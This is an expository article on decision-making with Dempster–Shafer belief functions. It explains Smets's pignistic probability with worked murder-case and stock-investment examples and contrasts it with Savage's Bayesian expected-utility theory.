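# Pignistic probability and expected utility: making decisions from a belief function

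## Belief functions and expected utility: the background

A belief function describes uncertain evidence by letting a person commit part of their belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members of the group. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s for problems of statistical inference, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The theory is also called Dempster–Shafer theory or evidence theory. Engineers use it, for example, to merge reports from several sensors and to assess the reliability of systems.

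Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, ranks actions by the average value of their results. Calculating that average requires a probability for each individual possibility, which a person with a belief function may not have. Philippe Smets proposed the best-known solution, which is to split any belief assigned to a group of possibilities equally among them before making a decision. This gives the pignistic probability, which is then used to calculate pignistic expected utility.

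### Evidence that points to a group

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, introduces the idea with a murder case that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the killer and can report only that it was a man. The witness is also drunk 20 per cent of the time. If the witness was sober, the killer is Peter or John, so the pair {Peter, John} gets a weight of 0.8. If the witness was drunk, the killer could be any of the three, so the remaining 0.2 goes to the whole group {Peter, John, Mary}. The testimony doesn't favour Peter over John, so no part of the 0.8 goes to either man alone. The 0.2 doesn't go to Mary alone either, since a drunk witness's report isn't evidence against her.

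The list of suspects is the frame, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m assigns a non-negative weight to each subset of the frame. The weights sum to 1, and the empty set has weight 0. The mass m(A) is the belief committed to A but not to any proper subset of A. A set with positive mass is called a focal set, and the murder case has two.

The chance of 0.8 applies to whether the witness was sober, not to who the killer was. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, compares the evidence with a situation in which chance determines the truth, whereas in the belief-function approach chance determines only what the evidence means. Shafer extended the comparison to arbitrary mass functions by imagining a coded message. The receiver doesn't know which code the sender used but knows the chance of each, and each code gives the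 message a different meaning.

Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, repeats an example from Kathryn Laskey. A spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn and sends back the word BANANA. The spy may be using either of two codes. Under the first (probability 1/3), the word means that the spy could not find out. Under the second (probability 2/3), it means that there will be no attack. The receiver therefore assigns mass 2/3 to {no attack} and 1/3 to {attack, no attack}.

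Two numbers summarise how a mass function bears on a set A. The belief in A is the total mass on sets that lie inside A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap it:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that share a member with A

The belief Bel(A) measures how far the evidence implies A, and the plausibility Pl(A) measures how far the evidence is compatible with A. Each function determines the other, because Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), and either function also determines the masses. Their values in the murder case are as follows.

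| The killer is | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 1 |
| John | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter or John | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 1 |

Beliefs do not add up as probabilities do. Peter and John each have belief 0, but the pair has belief 0.8. A belief of zero is also much weaker than a probability of zero. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, illustrates this with a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9 and reports that a limb has fallen on his car. Her report justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that none did, whereas probability theory would require 0.1 for the latter. The zero means only that Betty has given no reason to think the car is unharmed.

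There are two extreme cases. If all the mass lies on single possibilities, belief and plausibility coincide and the mass function is an ordinary probability, so probability theory is part of the theory of belief functions. If all the mass lies on the whole frame, every set short of the whole frame has belief 0 and every non-empty set has plausibility 1, which is how the theory represents complete ignorance. This differs from spreading probability evenly, because someone who gives each of the three suspects a probability of 1/3 thinks the odds are two to one that the killer is a man, while someone with all their mass on the frame has no opinion about the killer's sex.

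A belief function also defines a credal set, the set of all probability functions that give each event at least its belief value. Its members are the probability functions obtained by dividing each focal set's mass among its elements, in any proportions, and adding up what each possibility receives. In the murder example, one such division gives Peter 0.8 and Mary 0.2, and another gives Peter and John 0.5 each. An event's lowest probability across the credal set equals its belief, and its highest equals its plausibility. The pignistic probability is the member obtained by dividing each focal set's mass equally among its elements.

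### Combining evidence and conditioning

Evidence usually arrives in pieces. Dempster's rule merges two belief functions that rest on independent evidence. For every pair of focal sets, one from each source, multiply the masses and assign the product to the intersection of the two sets. Where the sets have no member in common, the pair is a contradiction; discard its product, and rescale what remains so that it sums to 1. In symbols, with κ standing for the total discarded,

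(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = (1 / (1 − κ)) × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B and C whose intersection is A

Shafer adds a second witness, Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9. If Sally agrees with Betty, the belief that a limb fell rises to 0.99, because the chance that neither is reliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If Sally instead reports that no limb fell, they cannot both be reliable, which rules out a case with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for the case in which only Betty is reliable, 0.09 for the case in which only Sally is, and 0.01 for neither. Dividing by their sum, 0.19, gives a belief of 9/19 that a limb fell and 9/19 that none did, with 1/19 uncommitted.

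Dempster's rule requires the pieces of evidence it combines to be independent. If Betty and Sally both report a burglar, but both might have mistaken a dog for one, their errors have a common source and the rule does not apply directly to their reports. Shafer's remedy is to add whether there was a dog to the frame as a separate question, with its own evidence.

Some critics object to the discarding step. In an example of Lotfi Zadeh's, one expert gives 0.99 to possibility a and 0.01 to b, while another gives 0.99 to c and 0.01 to b. Every combination except b with b is a contradiction, so the rule discards 0.9999 of the total and ends with complete certainty in b, which both experts thought very unlikely. Pichon replies that the conclusion follows if both experts are reliable, since one has ruled out c and the other has ruled out a. On this view, such a large conflict is a reason to doubt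 that the experts are reliable and independent. The reply is sound but limited, because it leaves the user to notice the conflict and act on it.

Conditioning, the operation of learning for certain that the truth lies in some set A, is a special case of the rule: combine the existing mass function with one that places all its mass on A. In practice each focal set loses its members outside A, any set with nothing left drops out, and the rest rescale. Suppose John turns out to have a perfect alibi. The 0.8 on {Peter, John} moves to Peter alone, and the 0.2 on all three moves to {Peter, Mary}. Belief in Peter's guilt jumps from 0 to 0.8. Denœux (2017), in *Introduction to belief functions*, gives the general formula in terms of plausibility:

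Pl(B given A) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(A)

For Mary this gives 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, which agrees with the masses. When the mass function is an ordinary probability, the formula reduces to the definition of conditional probability.

The alibi also exposes a disagreement about what a belief function is. If it is shorthand for its credal set, the natural way to learn about the alibi is to condition each probability function in the set separately. One function gives John 0.8 and Mary 0.2, so after the alibi Mary is certainly guilty. Another gives Peter 0.8 and John 0.2, so Peter is certainly guilty. The probability of Peter's guilt now ranges from 0 to 1, whereas Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.8. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, conclude that the credal-set reading is incompatible with Dempster's rule. Shafer (2016),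 in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, likewise regards the theory of lower bounds on probabilities as legitimate but different. Smets (2000) counted five interpretations of belief functions and complained that the common label "Dempster–Shafer theory" hides their differences. The credal set is still a correct mathematical description of the ways to divide the masses, which is often what matters for decisions.

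### Expected utility

A decision problem has a set of acts, a set of states of the world and an outcome for each act in each state. A utility function u attaches a number to every outcome, higher for better ones. If the states have probabilities, the expected utility of an act f is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), over all states s

The rule is to choose an act for which this number is highest.

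The classic argument for maximizing expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. When the states have probabilities, each act gives a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, which Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, sorts into three groups. First, the person can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings never run in a circle. The second condition, continuity, is that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q and another is worse. The third, independence, is that the person ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when they rank a gamble between P and a third lottery R at least as high as a gamble between Q and R with the same odds. A person meets these conditions exactly when there is a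 utility function whose expected value reproduces all their preferences. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof, which Denœux and Shenoy give in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's version, shows where the utilities come from. An outcome's utility is the number u for which the person would accept, as an even exchange for that outcome, a gamble that gives the best outcome with chance u and the worst otherwise. Replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ pᵢuᵢ, the expected utility. Since the person prefers a greater chance of the best outcome, they prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, if a middling outcome has utility 0.7, a lottery with equal chances of the best outcome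 and the middling one has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

When the probabilities are known, few theorists dispute that a rational person should choose this way, although Maurice Allais and later experimenters found that people often do not. But the argument assumes the probabilities, whereas Leonard Savage's theorem, the Bayesians' main resource, derives them from preferences. The collapsing step requires a probability pᵢ for each outcome, and a mass function supplies such numbers only for focal sets with a single member.

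### The investment example

Denœux's 2019 review illustrates the difficulty with an investor who must choose one stock when three economic scenarios are possible. The review starts with five stocks, but one of them never pays more than f1 and sometimes pays less, so it drops out at once. The other four have these utilities:

| Stock | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
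| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The investor's evidence about the scenarios is a mass function with four focal sets:

| Focal set | Mass |
|---|---|
| {1} | 0.4 |
| {1, 2} | 0.2 |
| {3} | 0.1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.3 |

In the coded-message interpretation, the evidence has a 0.4 chance of singling out state 1, a 0.2 chance of only ruling out state 3, and a 0.3 chance of giving no information about the state. State 1 has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.9, state 2 has belief 0 and plausibility 0.5, and state 3 has belief 0.1 and plausibility 0.4.

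An act transfers the mass on each set of states to the set of outcomes that the act could produce in those states. The resulting mass function over outcomes is the act's evidential lottery, the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery. If we write outcomes as their utilities, the evidential lottery of f1 places 0.4 on {37}, 0.2 on {37, 25}, 0.1 on {23} and 0.3 on {37, 25, 23}.

How much of the original vagueness remains depends on the act. In the murder case, a bet that pays €100 if the killer is a man, and nothing otherwise, gives an evidential lottery with mass 0.8 on {€100} and 0.2 on {€100, €0}. The 0.8 goes to {€100} because the bet pays the same whether Peter or John did it. A bet of the same size on Peter has all its mass on {€100, €0}, so the evidence gives no information about which amount it will pay.

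The masses alone do not determine the expected utility of f1. The masses on single states contribute 0.4 × 37 + 0.1 × 23 = 17.1, but the other half of the mass has no definite value. The 0.2 on {1, 2} could be assigned to 37, to 25, or to any mixture of the two, and the 0.3 on the whole frame could be divided among all three states in any way. The expected utility depends on how these masses are divided, and the choice can change which stock has the greatest expected utility. Two divisions show this, and both yield members of the credal set. The first assigns the 0.2 to state 1 and the 0.3 to state 3, giving the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The second assigns both masses to state 2, giving probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

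| Stock | Expected utility, first division | Expected utility, second division |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| f2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| f3 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| f4 | 23.2 | 49.3 |

Under the first division f1 is the best of the four stocks, and under the second it is the worst. The evidence is equally compatible with both, so f1's rank has to depend on something else, whether a principle of rational choice, the investor's attitude to vagueness or a convention.

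### The question Shafer's book left open

Shafer's 1976 book offers no guidance on making decisions from belief functions. Shafer wrote forty years later that it was "concerned only with probability judgement". Dempster did touch on decisions in his foreword to the book. In a passage that Denœux and Shenoy quote, he wrote that the statistician must stand ready to "upgrade his vaguer forms of belief into precisely additive probabilities", but he did not specify there how to do it. Shafer completed a paper on decisions in December 1982, but it stayed unpublished until 2016. Strat (1990) observed in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that the theory "lacks a formal procedure for making decisions", and added that no theory can prescribe an action when information is insufficient without some further assumption. The main proposals differ in the assumption they add.

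Smets used belief functions for reasoning and converted them into probabilities only when a decision had to be made, dividing each set's mass equally among its members. Others use the plausibility transformation, which makes each possibility's probability proportional to its plausibility. Bayesians see no need for a conversion, because they hold that a rational person has a single probability function from the start and uses it for both belief and action. The French decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray also avoided conversion. He applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly to evidential lotteries and valued each set of outcomes by its worst and best members. Other methods use the whole credal set, so some acts may be impossible to rank against each other. Shafer proposed replacing utilities with goals, because he thought people's values are often no more precise than their beliefs.

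## Smets's view: hold a belief function, bet with a probability

Philippe Smets, who worked at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, held that an agent such as the investor needs a belief function to record what the evidence supports and a probability function to choose a stock. His theory, the transferable belief model, has two levels. At the credal level, the agent holds beliefs and revises them as evidence arrives. At the pignistic level, the agent acts, using a probability function calculated from the belief function. The names come from the Latin *credo*, "I believe", and *pignus*, "a bet". The model is called "transferable" because mass moves when the agent rules out a possibility, as the 0.8 on {Peter, John} moved to Peter after John's alibi.

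Smets (1999), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, allows the agent to be a sensor or a computer program as well as a person, and describes a classifier that works on two levels. Each labelled example near a new case contributes a mass function about the new case's class, and Dempster's rule combines these mass functions. The classifier turns the result into probabilities only when it has to pick a class.

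### Why bets need probabilities and beliefs do not

Bayesians often defend probabilities with an argument about decisions. If an agent's bets don't fit any probability function, an opponent can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. According to Denœux, this is why Smets used probabilities for decisions. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, Smets (1990) accepts that coherent decisions require a probability function and keeps the rule of maximizing expected utility.

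Smets disagrees with the Bayesians about what the argument applies to. It concerns the numbers that an agent multiplies by utilities when choosing. It applies to belief only with the further premise that these numbers also measure how strongly the agent believes each possibility. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, rejects that premise and describes the probability function as "only the function needed to derive the best decision". His 1990 paper adds that an agent can hold a belief without revealing it in their behaviour. For example, someone who reads about an unsolved murder may have an opinion about who the killer is and never bet on it.

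Smets still thought a theory of belief had to account for decisions. Beliefs can't be observed directly, so without some link to choices, nobody could check the numbers that the theory assigns. He therefore needed a fixed rule for turning beliefs into bets. Many belief functions lead to the same bets on a given list of possibilities, so he proposed to infer an agent's beliefs from bets on several different lists.

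The gap in the Bayesian argument shows only that beliefs might not be probabilities. For a positive reason, Smets turns to another murder case, in which a witness testifies that the killer is male. The agent puts the witness's reliability at 0.7 and, before the testimony, thought a male and a female killer equally likely. A Bayesian calculates the probability of a male killer as

1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

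For Smets, the agent's belief that the killer is male is 0.7, the support that the testimony justifies. Smets argues that the other 0.15 would be relevant to belief only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male, which did not happen. The remaining 0.3 therefore stays on {male, female}. If the agent has to bet, that 0.3 is divided equally between "male" and "female", which raises the betting probability of "male" to 0.85. Smets's agent and the Bayesian would accept the same bets here, and they disagree only about whether 0.85 measures belief.

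Smets makes a similar case about complete ignorance. Three slips of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. An agent knows that exactly one proposition is true but hasn't read any of them. By symmetry, the agent should believe each to the same degree, α. Smets adds that the agent has no more reason to believe C than to believe "A or B", so "A or B" should also get α. No probability function meets both conditions, since it would have to give "A or B" twice the probability of C. The beliefs in A and B also both count towards "A or B" in a belief function, so α must be at least 2α. A belief function can therefore meet the conditions only if α is 0, which it does by putting all the mass on the whole frame.

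A Bayesian can reject the second condition on the ground that "A or B" can be true in two ways and C in only one. Smets's agent reasons this way when betting, and gives C a probability of 1/3 and "A or B" a probability of 2/3. The argument is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks that belief should measure support from evidence, and that counting the ways a proposition could be true provides no such support.

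In their foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), Dempster and Shafer wrote that some authors, including Smets, had tried to distance the theory from probability, but that they had long regarded it as a way of using probability. In Shafer's coded-message comparison, each mass is the probability that the message has a particular meaning. For Smets, a mass is a part of the agent's belief, and it does not require an underlying probability function, known or unknown. The pignistic probability is therefore not an estimate of an unknown true probability.

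### From 1982 to 2005

Smets's 1990 paper credits the equal division to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade and to P. M. Williams, who all proposed it in 1982, Williams in the published discussion of a paper by Shafer. It is called the generalized principle of insufficient reason. The original principle gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, and the generalized one does so separately inside each focal set. Smets regarded these earlier proposals as intuitive suggestions that nobody had justified.

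Smets came to the subject through medicine. His 1978 doctoral thesis, included in his annotated list *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, was on a mathematical model of medical diagnosis. He distinguished the two levels in several papers of 1988 and 1989, and derived the equal division from axioms in the 1990 paper. The paper takes the word *pignus* from a 1961 article by the statistician C. A. B. Smith. The derivation applies to any measure of belief that never falls when a set gains members, so users of other theories, such as possibility theory, could convert their beliefs in the same way.

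*The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) is the standard statement of the two-level theory. The main axiom in the derivation, linearity, requires that a mixture of two belief functions convert to the same mixture of their pignistic probabilities. Smets (2005) defended this axiom by arguing that it is "unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility.

### The formula

To calculate the pignistic probability of a possibility x, take every focal set that contains x, divide its mass by the number of its members, and add up the results:

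BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all focal sets A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of members of A. In the first murder case, Peter receives half of the 0.8 on {Peter, John} and a third of the 0.2 on all three suspects, or about 0.467 in total. John receives the same, and Mary receives only a third of the 0.2, about 0.067. The probability of a set is the sum of its members' probabilities, so the probability that the killer is a man is about 0.933.

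An event's pignistic probability always lies between its belief and its plausibility, which are 0.8 and 1 for the event that the killer is male. This is because a focal set inside the event contributes all of its mass, one that partly overlaps it contributes a fraction, and one outside it contributes nothing. The pignistic probability also depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities, so Smets requires the agent to choose a betting frame before converting the belief function into probabilities.

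The formula assumes that the empty set has no mass. Smets drops that requirement and leaves contradictory mass there instead of discarding it. He gives it two possible meanings: either the truth may lie outside the frame, or the sources conflict. The agent then rescales only on converting:

BetP(x) = (1 / (1 − m(∅))) × Σ m(A) / |A|, over all non-empty focal sets A that contain x

When Betty and Sally contradict each other, the empty set has mass 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for the other sets. The pignistic probability that a limb fell is (0.09 + 0.005) / 0.19 = 0.5, where 0.09 is the mass supporting Betty's report and 0.005 is half of the uncommitted mass.

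Rescaling before the conversion gives the same answer, so Smets's change has no effect on the bet, but it lets the agent still see the 0.81 and question the sources. With Zadeh's two experts, Smets's agent would also have a warning, the 0.9999 on the empty set, but if forced to bet without re-examining the sources, would still give possibility b a probability of 1. If all the mass is on the empty set, the formula divides by zero and gives no probability.

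### The investor's choice

Dividing each of the investor's masses equally gives the following shares:

| Focal set | Mass | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – |
| {1, 2} | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| {3} | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BetP | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The investor then calculates expected utility in the ordinary way:

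| Stock | Calculation | Pignistic expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.6 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.2 × 23 | 31.8 |
| f2 | 0.6 × 49 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 2 | 43.8 |
| f3 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 96 + 0.2 × 1 | 21.8 |
| f4 | 0.6 × 22 + 0.2 × 76 + 0.2 × 25 | 33.4 |

The investor buys f2, which pays well in the most likely state. This choice depends little on dividing the masses equally. f2 does better than f3 and f4 however the investor divides them. Only f1 can beat it, and only if state 3 receives more than 0.26 of the 0.3 on the whole frame while nearly all of the 0.2 on {1, 2} goes to state 1. The order of the other three stocks depends more on the division. For example, the equal division puts f1 ten points ahead of f3, but assigning both uncommitted masses to state 2 puts f3 twenty points ahead of f1.

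### An average inside each focal set

The same numbers come out of a calculation that never mentions the probabilities of the states. Insert the formula for BetP into the expected utility of an act f, and then group the terms by focal set instead of by state:

Σ BetP(x) × u(f(x)), over all states x

= Σ u(f(x)) × [Σ m(A) / |A|, over all A that contain x], over all states x

= Σ m(A) × [(1 / |A|) × Σ u(f(x)), over all x in A], over all focal sets A

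The expression in brackets on the last line is the plain average of the act's utilities inside A. The pignistic rule thus averages utility within each focal set and then weights the averages by mass. For f2 the four averages are 49, 59.5, 2 and about 40.33, and the calculation is

0.4 × 49 + 0.2 × 59.5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 40.33 = 43.8

If every focal set has a single member, the rule needs no averaging and reduces to ordinary expected utility. If all the mass is on the whole frame, the rule gives every state equal weight. Denœux identifies this as the Laplace criterion for choosing when nothing is known about the states. Under complete ignorance the four stocks average 28.3, 40.3, 33.7 and 41, so the investor would buy f4. The evidence for state 1, where f4 pays 22 and f2 pays 49, changes the choice to f2.

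The calculation takes the plain average of the utilities in each set, then weights these averages by mass. In the coded-message interpretation, the masses are probabilities, so the weighting is ordinary expected utility. Only the plain average goes beyond the evidence, and a different rule could use the worst utility in each set, or a mixture of the worst and best, instead. Smets doesn't treat masses as probabilities, so his axioms have to justify both the averaging and the weighting.

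### The Shapley value

The pignistic probability is mathematically identical to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory to divide the proceeds of a joint project. The calculation starts from the amount each group of players could earn. Players join one at a time, and each receives credit for the increase in earnings when they arrive. This credit depends on the order of arrival, so a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

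To apply this to beliefs, treat the possibilities as players and let the earnings of a group be its belief. In the first murder case, {Peter, John} has belief 0.8, all three suspects together have belief 1, and every other group has belief 0. The six orders give these credits:

| Order of arrival | Peter | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, John, Mary | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Peter, Mary, John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
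| John, Peter, Mary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| John, Mary, Peter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary, Peter, John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, John, Peter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |

The averages are the pignistic probabilities. A focal set's mass counts as belief only once the last of its members is added, so the whole mass is credited to that member. Over all orders, each member is last equally often, so each receives an equal share of the mass. Smets first derived the pignistic probability in this form, then obtained the equal division from it. He also showed that using plausibility instead of belief gives the same answer. A focal set's mass counts towards plausibility as soon as its first member is added, and each member is also first equally often.

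The identity gives the pignistic probability a second interpretation, as the average amount by which adding a possibility raises belief. But it isn't independent evidence for the equal division, because Shapley derived his value from conditions that closely resemble Smets's axioms: additivity, symmetry and giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing. Someone who doubts the axioms for beliefs won't be reassured that they are appealing principles for sharing money.

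### What the conversion discards

Two agents bet on a coin toss. One knows that the coin is fair and puts mass 0.5 on {heads} and 0.5 on {tails}. The other knows nothing about the coin and puts all the mass on {heads, tails}. Both have a pignistic probability of 0.5 for heads, as does anyone who puts equal masses on {heads} and {tails} and the rest on {heads, tails}. The pignistic probability therefore shows how an agent will bet, but not how much evidence the agent has.

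The loss grows quickly with the size of the frame. With n possibilities, a mass function that puts nothing on the empty set has 2ⁿ − 2 numbers that can vary freely, while a probability function has n − 1. The counts are 6 and 2 for the three economic scenarios, and 1,022 and 9 for ten. Nobody can recover the investor's mass function from the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Smets considers this harmless because the agent keeps the belief function and uses the pignistic probability for only one decision. When new evidence arrives, the agent combines it with the belief function and calculates a new probability. If a witness who is reliable 60 per cent of the time reports that the coin landed heads, the probability of heads rises to 0.8 for the ignorant agent but only to about 0.71 for the one who knows that the coin is fair.

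Smets also uses this point to answer a question he raises at the end of his 1990 paper, why anyone should bother with belief functions if decisions rest on probabilities anyway. After learning something new, an agent who keeps only the probability will usually reach different probabilities from one who keeps the belief function, and may therefore make different decisions.

The answer works for an agent who expects more evidence, but it doesn't help with a decision the agent must make now. Before the witness speaks, the two agents will pay the same price for a bet on heads, because the ignorant agent's belief function affects that price only through the probability of 0.5 it yields. Smets accepts this because he thinks a rational bettor needs only a probability. Someone who thinks ignorance is itself a reason for caution will want a rule in which the uncommitted mass directly affects the choice.

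## The Bayesian view: one probability for belief and for action

Bayesians use a single probability function for belief and for betting, and revise it by conditioning when they learn something. They see no need for the two levels that Smets distinguishes.

### Savage's theorem

The main argument for the Bayesian view is a theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given. Savage assumed only that the agent can rank acts, where an act is any function from states to outcomes. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that the ranking has to cover every conceivable act, including acts the agent will never be able to choose. If the ranking satisfies seven axioms, the agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility. According to the encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective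 expected utility model*, the ranking then determines a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The first axiom requires the agent to rank any two acts, and its preferences must not form a cycle. The second, the sure-thing principle, concerns two acts that have the same outcomes as each other whenever an event E does not occur. Replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes must not change the agent's preference between the acts. Savage's example was a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic "that finds such ready acceptance". *On rereading Savage* (2021) objects that the example illustrates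 a simpler rule, dominance, because the businessman compares two acts and the axiom concerns four.

Four bets on the first murder case show what the axiom requires. Each pays €100 if the killer is among the people named:

| Bet on | Belief | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 0.467 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.067 |
| Peter or John | 0.8 | 0.933 |
| Mary or John | 0 | 0.533 |

Adding a €100 prize if John is guilty turns the bet on Peter into a bet on Peter or John, and the bet on Mary into a bet on Mary or John. An agent who valued each bet at its belief would be indifferent between Peter and Mary, yet would pay €80 for the bet on Peter or John and nothing for the bet on Mary or John. This violates the sure-thing principle. The pignistic probabilities satisfy it, because adding John raises the probability of winning either bet by 0.467. Bayesians treat the principle as a standard for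 how people should choose, though people often violate it when they don't know some of the odds, as in Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem.

Two more axioms let Savage define probability by betting. The agent must rank outcomes the same way in every state, and their choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. One event is then more probable than another if the agent would rather bet on the first. To turn this ordering into numbers, Savage assumed that the states can be divided as finely as necessary, for example by tossing a coin many times. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally probable results. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a set of 600 of these results, but would rather bet on a set of 700 than on rain, the probability of rain is between 0.59 and 0.68. More tosses narrow the range. Of the other two axioms, one excludes an agent who is indifferent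 to everything, and the other deals with infinite sets of outcomes.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) emphasizes that an observer can check the axioms of this approach by looking at how the agent ranks acts. This advantage lets the Bayesian explain what a degree of belief is by pointing to the agent's choices. Critics of Shafer's 1976 book complained that he had no such explanation.

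Smets answers that the theorem concerns betting, not belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms with preferences that have little to do with their actual beliefs, but the best explanation of preferences that satisfy the axioms is that the probabilities are the agent's beliefs. That is a reasonable default, but Smets offers another explanation of the same choices. On a fixed betting frame, his agent maximizes expected utility, as Savage requires. An observer who applied the theorem to this agent would recover the pignistic probability but not the belief function behind it.

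Shafer goes further and doubts that the axioms settle how to act. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argued that Savage relied on assumptions that experiments had refuted, so Bayesians could not dismiss people's violations as irrelevant. For Shafer, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy to a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the analogy is only sometimes convincing. He had already argued in *Constructive Probability* (1981) that people construct their utilities largely by making choices, and that an ideal of rationality is worth following only if it suits our needs and abilities. These objections also apply to Smets, whose agent needs precise utilities and a precise probability for every decision.

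### Ignorance as a prior over chances

Although the informed and ignorant agents in the coin example both gave heads a probability of 0.5, a Bayesian can still tell them apart by their beliefs about the coin's chance of heads, meaning the proportion of heads it would produce in the long run. The informed agent is certain that this chance is 0.5. The ignorant agent's prior, the probability function it holds before seeing any data, is spread over all chances from 0 to 1.

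If that prior is uniform, the probability of heads after r heads and s tails is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

After one toss lands heads, the ignorant agent's probability of heads rises to 2/3, and after ten heads in a row it is 11/12. The informed agent stays at 0.5 throughout. A Bayesian can therefore distinguish ignorance from knowledge without a belief function, by how quickly the agent learns.

This works because the agent can toss the coin again. It helps less when only one toss matters, since both agents give that toss a probability of 0.5 and respond the same way to a witness's report about it. In a murder case there may be no repeatable process. The Bayesian can still compare the evidence with known chances, but Shafer warns that a good comparison may not be available.

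Smets objects that ignorance gives no reason to choose one prior over another. He imagines a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. With no other information, a Bayesian guard might give C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3. The next page of the manual explains that C1 occurs exactly when D1 does. The guard must now give C1 and D1 the same probability, but has no obvious reason to change one number instead of the other.

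Smets's guard has a belief of 0 in both C1 and D1, so the guard does not have to revise these beliefs after the discovery. The guard bets on C1 at 1/2 when the betting frame lists the states of C, and on D1 at 1/3 when it lists the states of D. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the two priors, but it makes the price of a bet depend on how someone describes the event. A Bayesian can fairly answer that choosing a betting frame is just as arbitrary.

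### Learning by the same rules

Using one probability function also connects today's plans with tomorrow's choices. Take two acts, f and g, that have the same outcomes outside an event E. Those outcomes cancel when the agent compares the acts:

EU(f) − EU(g)

= Σ p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))], over all states s in E

= p(E) × [EU(f given E) − EU(g given E)]

If f is the better plan for the case in which E occurs, it is still better after the agent learns E and conditions on it. The sure-thing principle lets the agent compare acts "given E" without considering their outcomes if E does not occur. Savage's axioms concern preferences at one time, so they do not by themselves require an agent to keep to a plan. But an agent who conditions never has a reason to abandon a plan just because E turned out to be true. Smets's agent may have such a reason, because the pignistic probability calculated after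 learning E need not equal the old pignistic probability conditioned on E.

Shafer cautions that conditioning requires the agent to judge that the only direct effect of the news is to establish E, and that nobody selected the news to mislead. He thinks new evidence is seldom so simple. He also thinks conditioning probabilities makes the answer depend too much on the prior. His example is a detective who traces a burglar to a rooming house, which justifies a belief of 0.95 that one of the roomers is guilty. When some roomers produce airtight alibis, a belief function still assigns 0.95 to the remaining roomers as a group.

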